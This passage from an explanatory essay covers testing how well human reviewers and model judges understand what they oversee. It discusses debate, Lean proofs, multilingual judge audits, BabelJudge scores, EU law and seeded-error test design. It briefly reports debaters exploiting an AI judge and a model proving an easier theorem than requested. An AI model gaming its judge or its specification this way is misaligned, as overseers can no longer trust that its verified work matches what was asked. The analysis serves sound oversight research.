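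The weakest judges may find a shared answer easier to check than an argument. Jiang and colleagues had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 2.8 and 3.7 points. This evidence comes from only one pair of models.

Developers could also use debate to train models, and the debaters would then learn to do whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a weaker model as the judge. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but the trained model's accuracy levelled off below what training with known answers can reach. The paper predicts that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can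 do.

### Proofs that a computer checks

An overseer can check some claims without understanding the arguments for them. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. It rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. The overseer's comprehension of the proof makes no difference, so this is a case of the flat line from the first section.

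The advantage grows with the length of the proof. A reader with a 99.9% chance of following each step has about one chance in 22,000 of following 10,000 independent steps. The theorem itself may use only five definitions. If she has a 98% chance of understanding each, she has about a 90% chance of understanding them all.

She does need to understand those definitions, because the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem as written. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a dosing program never gives more than the daily limit, and writes this as "the limit minus the amount given is never below zero". In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 24 − 30 equals 0. The theorem is therefore true of every program, including one that gives ten times the limit, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. The developer should have written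 that the amount given is at most the limit. The two statements mean the same in ordinary arithmetic, so a reader who doesn't know how Lean defines subtraction would probably approve either.

An overseer must also check that the author has not slipped in a convenient assumption as an axiom. If the system she is judging writes both the theorem and the proof, training may reward it for proving something easier than the user requested.

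Even a well-written theorem depends on facts that people supply. If someone enters the limit for penicillin as 24 million units instead of 2.4 million, the program will enforce the wrong limit and the proof will still be valid, so a pharmacist has to get that number right. Most of the advice a nurse needs, such as when to send a patient to hospital, has no agreed formal statement that anyone could prove.

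## Testing an overseer's comprehension before deployment

An organisation can test how well a reviewer or a model judge handles Swahili answers before relying on its verdicts. Researchers who use model judges often skip this test. For *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, A. Seza Doğruöz and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and found 33 papers that used a model judge in several languages or in a low-resource one. They recorded how the researchers behind each paper had checked their judge.

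| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people or known answers, in every language | 15 |
| Against people, in some of the languages | 3 |
| Against people, in English only | 2 |
| Against people, languages not stated | 3 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| None | 8 |

Even the top 15 papers include two that studied only one language. Another, by Dinh and colleagues (2024), reported a single correlation for English and German combined, which could hide a weak result in one of them. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where ratings already existed. Doğruöz and colleagues point out that English needs this check least.

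Three of the eight papers with no comprehension check evaluated answers in low-resource languages. Thakur and colleagues (2025), for example, had GPT-4o compare answers in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct.

Doğruöz and colleagues recommend testing a judge in every language it will work in. People should rate at least a sample of the items, and researchers should report confidence intervals and describe the raters' knowledge of the language and the subject. The survey also advises researchers to consider simpler automatic measures first, and to test for cultural and specialist knowledge separately from language. It does not specify how many items a test needs or how well a judge must do.

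A test needs many items to measure an overseer's accuracy precisely. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), five annotators checked a model judge's verdicts in seven languages, including English, Igbo and Yoruba. They confirmed 104 of 117 verdicts, or 88.9%, with a 95% interval of 81.9% to 93.4%. If the verdicts were split evenly, each language would have about 17, and if the annotators confirmed 15 of the 17 in Yoruba, the interval for that language would be 66% to 97%. The annotators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

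### Proficiency, comprehension and seeded errors

The easiest option is to use an existing test result, such as a language certificate for a person or a Global MMLU score for a model. These general tests can rule out the weakest candidates. The Spanish students at A2 reported far fewer contradictions than those at B1, so an employer could reasonably turn down anyone below B1 for texts of that difficulty. The tests are much less useful for choosing among good candidates, since even C1 readers missed more than half of the reversed claims in English.

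General tests are also only a rough guide to how well a model will judge. Alloula and colleagues found only a moderate link between a model's knowledge in a language and its judgements of safety. Son and colleagues found that testing model judges in English or with machine-translated tests did not predict how useful they were in other languages.

A second kind of test uses the material the overseer will work on. An employer could give our Swahili reviewer 20 of the assistant's answers and ask her to translate every sentence that contains a number, a warning or a "not". This would reveal gaps in her medical vocabulary that a general exam would miss. It would also check whether she understands details that questions about the gist tend to leave out.

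An overseer who can't read a dose can't reliably check it, so her score on a translation test limits how well she can do the job. But a good score doesn't show that she will check the dose. The test gives her the sentences that matter, and at work she has to find them herself. Some of Lin and colleagues' model judges answered a question correctly and then approved someone else's wrong answer to it.

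Testing with seeded errors is the closest to the overseer's actual job, and it is the only kind of test that measures the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Its main weakness is that it covers only the faults somebody thought of. A reviewer might catch every wrong dose in the test and then miss a kind of mistake that nobody seeded, especially if developers have trained the system on her past verdicts. Results for one kind of fault also may not carry over to another. Sitaram and colleagues (2025), one of the papers in the survey, compared GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries with people's. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 on whether a summary assumed someone's gender, 0.14 on whether it got the gender wrong, and 0.03 on the summary's quality.

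A reviewer can also miss an error for different reasons. Gaube and colleagues describe three conditions for noticing a problem in an AI system: the evidence must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. An employer can find out which of these failed by going over each missed error with the reviewer. If she can't translate the faulty sentence, she needs to learn more Swahili. If she translates it correctly but doesn't know the right dose, she needs a reference book. If she can translate it and knows the dose, she probably read too fast or never made the comparison, so language lessons won't help.

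### BabelJudge

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes a free tool that tests model judges with seeded errors in any language. The tool takes a good answer, damages a copy, and asks the judge which version is better. Nobody has to label the answers, because the undamaged version should always win. The tool can damage an answer in five ways:

- cut off the last sentences
- change the order of the sentences
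- change the numbers at random
- delete names and other capitalised words
- repeat sentences, so that the answer gets longer but no better

The judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the two versions swapped. The tool then combines four results into one score:

*R* = (0.6*a* + 0.4*o*) × (1 − 0.8|*d*|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2*v* − 1))

Here *a* is accuracy, the share of verdicts that favour the undamaged version, and *o* is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. The difference *d* is how much more often the undamaged version wins when it comes first, and *v* is how often the judge prefers an answer padded with repeated sentences. For Swahili, *a* was 0.66, *o* was 0.48, *d* was −0.08 and *v* was 0.175, so the score is (0.396 + 0.192) × 0.936 × 1, or 0.55. KC recommends using a judge in practice only if it scores at least 0.65.

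KC tested one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on ten texts in each of four languages. It damaged each text in five ways, each at two levels of severity, which makes 100 pairs per language. The last three columns of the table follow from KC's published rates if the judge never called a tie, and the rates fit that assumption.

| Language | Accuracy | Score | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Verdict changed with order |
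|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.714 | 67 | 0 | 33 |
| English | 0.815 | 0.700 | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.695 | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.550 | 40 | 8 | 52 |

When the judge's Swahili verdict stayed the same in both orders, it was right 40 times out of 48, so KC is too harsh in saying that it was effectively flipping a coin. KC's reason is that the verdict changed with the order in more than half of the Swahili pairs. In English and Hindi, the judge was right every time its verdict stayed the same. Asking in both orders and treating a changed verdict as "I don't know" would therefore make this judge considerably safer, although it would leave more than half of the Swahili pairs undecided.

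KC reports that Swahili scored 23 points below Hindi and argues that accuracy alone understates this gap. But Swahili scored 0.550 and Hindi 0.714, a gap of 16 points, which is slightly smaller than the 17.5-point gap in accuracy. The 23 is probably a percentage, since 0.550 is 23% lower than 0.714.

The test is too small to support firm conclusions about Swahili. All 100 pairs come from the same ten texts, so one or two odd texts could noticeably change the result, and KC acknowledges that ten are too few for choosing between judges. The texts also seem to have differed between languages. If the Swahili answers were short or poorly written, the judge would have looked worse in Swahili even if it understood all four languages equally well.

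A judge can also spot several of the faults without understanding the text. Someone who knows no Swahili can see that a sentence appears twice or that one version stops early. Other faults may have little or no effect on some texts, which the tool doesn't allow for. Deleting capitalised words may do little in Hindi and Arabic, which have no capital letters, and changing the numbers does nothing to a text without any. KC doesn't give separate results for each kind of damage, so we can't tell whether the judge noticed wrong numbers in Swahili or mostly noticed repetition.

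The task is even easier when the judge sees both versions side by side. A judge comparing "2.4 million units" with "250,000 units" knows that one is wrong, whereas our reviewer sees only one answer and has to notice on her own that the number might be wrong.

The weights in the formula and the cut-off of 0.65 are also arbitrary. KC chose the penalties so that clearly biased judges would score below 0.65, but did not relate 0.65 to any real consequence. A judge that flips a coin scores 0.5, so half of the scale is below chance. A judge that picks the damaged version 30% of the time would pass with a score of 0.652 if its mistakes were random and did not depend on the order of the two versions. The penalty for preferring padded answers applies only when a judge prefers them more than half the time. That never happened, so the penalty did not affect any of the four scores.

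Swahili would fail however KC divided the weight between accuracy and consistency. English passes with the published weights but would fail, with a score of 0.647, if accuracy counted for 0.3 and consistency for 0.7.

### What the law requires

European Union law will soon require the people who oversee certain AI systems to be competent, but it doesn't specify how to test them. According to the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's guide to the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. According to the guide's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

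The two articles mention no language level, exam or maximum error rate. They also apply only to people, so they set no standard for a model judge.

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff in learning about AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

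Technical standards may eventually define competence more precisely. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The European standards bodies are still working on the others.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closer to addressing comprehension. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publicly report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications and language skills. They must also report indicators of accuracy in each of these languages for their automated moderation, but not for their human moderators. For example, a platform doesn't have to measure how many harmful posts a Maltese-speaking moderator misses. It also doesn't have to report anything about moderators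 for Swahili, Amharic or Arabic, because these are not official EU languages.

### A language test for pilots

Since 2008, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has required pilots on international flights and the controllers who speak to them to test at Level 4 ("Operational") or higher on a six-level scale of language proficiency. It introduced the requirement after investigators identified poor English as a factor in accidents that killed hundreds of people.

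Examiners rate a candidate's pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction, and the lowest of the six ratings becomes the overall level. At Level 4, a pilot understands most ordinary speech about work, but may be slower or need to ask for clarification when something unexpected happens. Candidates at this level should retake the test at least every three years.

A group of aviation and language specialists chose Level 4 by judgement, without data on how often people at each level misunderstand one another over the radio. The cut-off therefore doesn't show how much more dangerous a Level 3 pilot is than a Level 4 one. It is also hard to tell whether the requirement has prevented accidents, because they are rare and usually have several causes.

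The quality of the tests is another problem, because each national authority approves its own. J. Charles Alderson surveyed the organisations that offer the tests and concluded, in *A Survey of Aviation English Tests* (2010), that several tests gave little reason for confidence in their results.

A good test score also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will understand an unclear speaker. In *Understanding Aviation English as a Lingua Franca* (2009), Kim and Elder report that Korean aviation staff blamed misunderstandings partly on native speakers, some of whom strayed from the standard phrases. Similarly, a reviewer who passes a test on clearly written answers may do worse once the assistant starts writing long, complicated ones.

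Two of ICAO's rules would still be useful for overseers: scoring candidates by their lowest rating and retesting them. The first prevents a candidate from making up for poor comprehension with good pronunciation. An employer could likewise give a low rating to a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong drugs but misses wrong doses. Retesting matters even more for a model judge than for a pilot, because a developer can replace the model overnight.

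### Choosing a pass mark for the Swahili reviewer

Suppose a clinic wants to test our reviewer with 60 seeded errors. A common way to set the pass mark is the Angoff method. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough for the job, and each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would catch each error. The clinic averages the experts' estimates for each error, then adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

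Here the panel might consist of nurses who speak fluent Swahili. These are invented estimates for five types of error.

| Seeded error | Number | Average estimate | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or other number | 12 | 95% | 11.4 |
| Wrong drug or illness | 12 | 95% | 11.4 |
| Added or missing "not" | 12 | 90% | 10.8 |
| Missing warning | 12 | 75% | 9.0 |
| Contradiction between distant sentences | 12 | 70% | 8.4 |
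| Total | 60 | 85% | 51.0 |

To pass, the reviewer would have to catch 51 of the 60 errors. Basing the pass mark on a panel's estimates is more transparent than choosing a round number, because anyone who disagrees can see which estimate to dispute. But experts struggle to imagine a candidate who would only just pass, and another panel might arrive at 46 or 55. Organisers often show the panel how real candidates did and let its members revise their estimates.

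A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't measure the harm a candidate might let through. If the assistant writes 1,000 answers a week and 5% are faulty, a reviewer who catches 85% of the faults still approves seven or eight faulty answers a week. The clinic should decide whether that rate is acceptable before it looks at anyone's score, and it could reasonably decide that the rate is too high for answers about doses.

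### The test itself

The clinic takes 120 answers the assistant wrote in Swahili, and two fluent speakers with medical training confirm that they are sound. One of them then inserts a single error into each of 60 answers, keeping the Swahili just as good so that clumsy phrasing doesn't reveal the error. She also makes harmless changes to the other 60, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The reviewer doesn't know how many answers contain errors and never sees two versions of the same answer.

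For each answer, she can choose "flag", "approve" or "I do not understand". The results might look like this.

| | Flag | Approve | "I do not understand" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 48 | 5 | 7 | 60 |
| Sound answers | 6 | 46 | 8 | 60 |

Her detection rate is 48/60, or 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. Her false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of about 5% to 20%. The difference between the two, *Q*, is 0.7, but could plausibly be from 0.54 to 0.80.

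The reviewer caught three errors too few to pass, but the interval for her detection rate includes the required 85%, so bad luck could explain the shortfall. A reviewer who caught 51, just enough to pass, might also really be below standard. A test with 60 errors will sometimes fail good reviewers and pass bad ones. Because the answers are medical, the clinic should probably require the reviewer to show that she is good enough, rather than assume she is until the test proves otherwise.

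She missed 12 errors, but she approved only five of those answers and used the third option, saying she didn't understand, for the other seven. If a second reviewer checks every answer she doesn't understand, only the five she approved get through without a second check, or 8% of the faulty answers (with an interval of 4% to 18%). At work, this would send about 13% of all answers to the second reviewer. If there is no second reviewer and she approves answers she doesn't understand by default, all 12 get through.

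The clinic could also ask for her best guess whenever she chooses "I do not understand". If those guesses are no better than chance, she has a good sense of what she can't judge. If most of them are right, she is too cautious and sends the second reviewer more work than necessary.

### How many errors are enough

With only 12 errors of each type, the test gives a very uncertain estimate of how well a reviewer catches any single type. If she catches 9 of the 12 missing warnings, her rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 91%. Requiring a minimum score on every type would also reject some good reviewers by chance. If the minimum were 9 out of 12, a reviewer who truly catches 90% of each type would fail at least one of the five types about 12% of the time.

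For the most dangerous errors, the clinic may want evidence that the reviewer misses no more than 5%. To rule out a higher miss rate with 95% confidence, it would need to see her catch 59 wrong doses out of 59. If she misses exactly 5%, her chance of catching *n* errors in a row is 0.95^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59, where it is 4.8%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, she would have to catch 299 out of 299.

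This test is hard even for an excellent reviewer. One who catches 98% of wrong doses has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. The clinic can make the test longer so that she can miss an error and still pass. With 93 errors she can miss one, and with 124 she can miss two.

A reviewer may also do better in the test than at work. Half of the test answers are faulty, compared with perhaps 5% of real ones, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. Airports deal with this by adding fake images of weapons to some X-ray scans during ordinary shifts. The clinic could likewise add a few seeded errors to the reviewer's normal work each week, provided it removes those answers before they reach a nurse. This would also show whether her detection rate falls when she is tired or when the assistant changes.

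### Finding the shape of the curve

A single test measures the reviewer's performance at only one level of comprehension. To find out whether her performance declines steadily as she understands less or drops at some threshold, the clinic has to test her at several levels. It can vary her comprehension by translating more or fewer of the words she doesn't know, while keeping the answers equally difficult. This is better than using harder texts, which would often contain harder medicine too. Separate questions on each text would measure how much she understood.

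Suppose the clinic uses five levels, and her detection rate rises from 40% at the lowest to 80% at the highest. If the rise is linear, she will catch 50% of errors at the second level and 70% at the fourth, a difference of 20 points. If there is a sharp threshold at the middle level, she will catch 40% at the second and 80% at the fourth, a difference of 40 points. With 60 errors per level, chance would make the results fit the wrong shape better about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 100 with 240 errors per level. A gentler bend, with a difference of 30 points, would be mistaken for a straight line about one time in eight even with 240 errors per level.

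Such a test takes a lot of a reviewer's time. At four minutes per answer, the original 120 answers take eight hours. Testing five levels, each with 60 errors and 60 sound answers, takes a working week in total, and using 240 of each per level takes four weeks. Sharing the answers among several reviewers would save time, but averaging their results could hide differences between their thresholds.

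A model judge could judge all 2,400 answers in an afternoon. The clinic could also have it judge English versions of the same answers, with the same errors, and compare the two detection rates to see how much worse it does in Swahili. The clinic should give the judge each answer several times, because a judge whose verdicts vary may not have understood the answer. Devine (2024), also in the survey, had GPT-4 rank the same seven chatbot answers five times, shown in different orders, and only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers kept the same rank every time.
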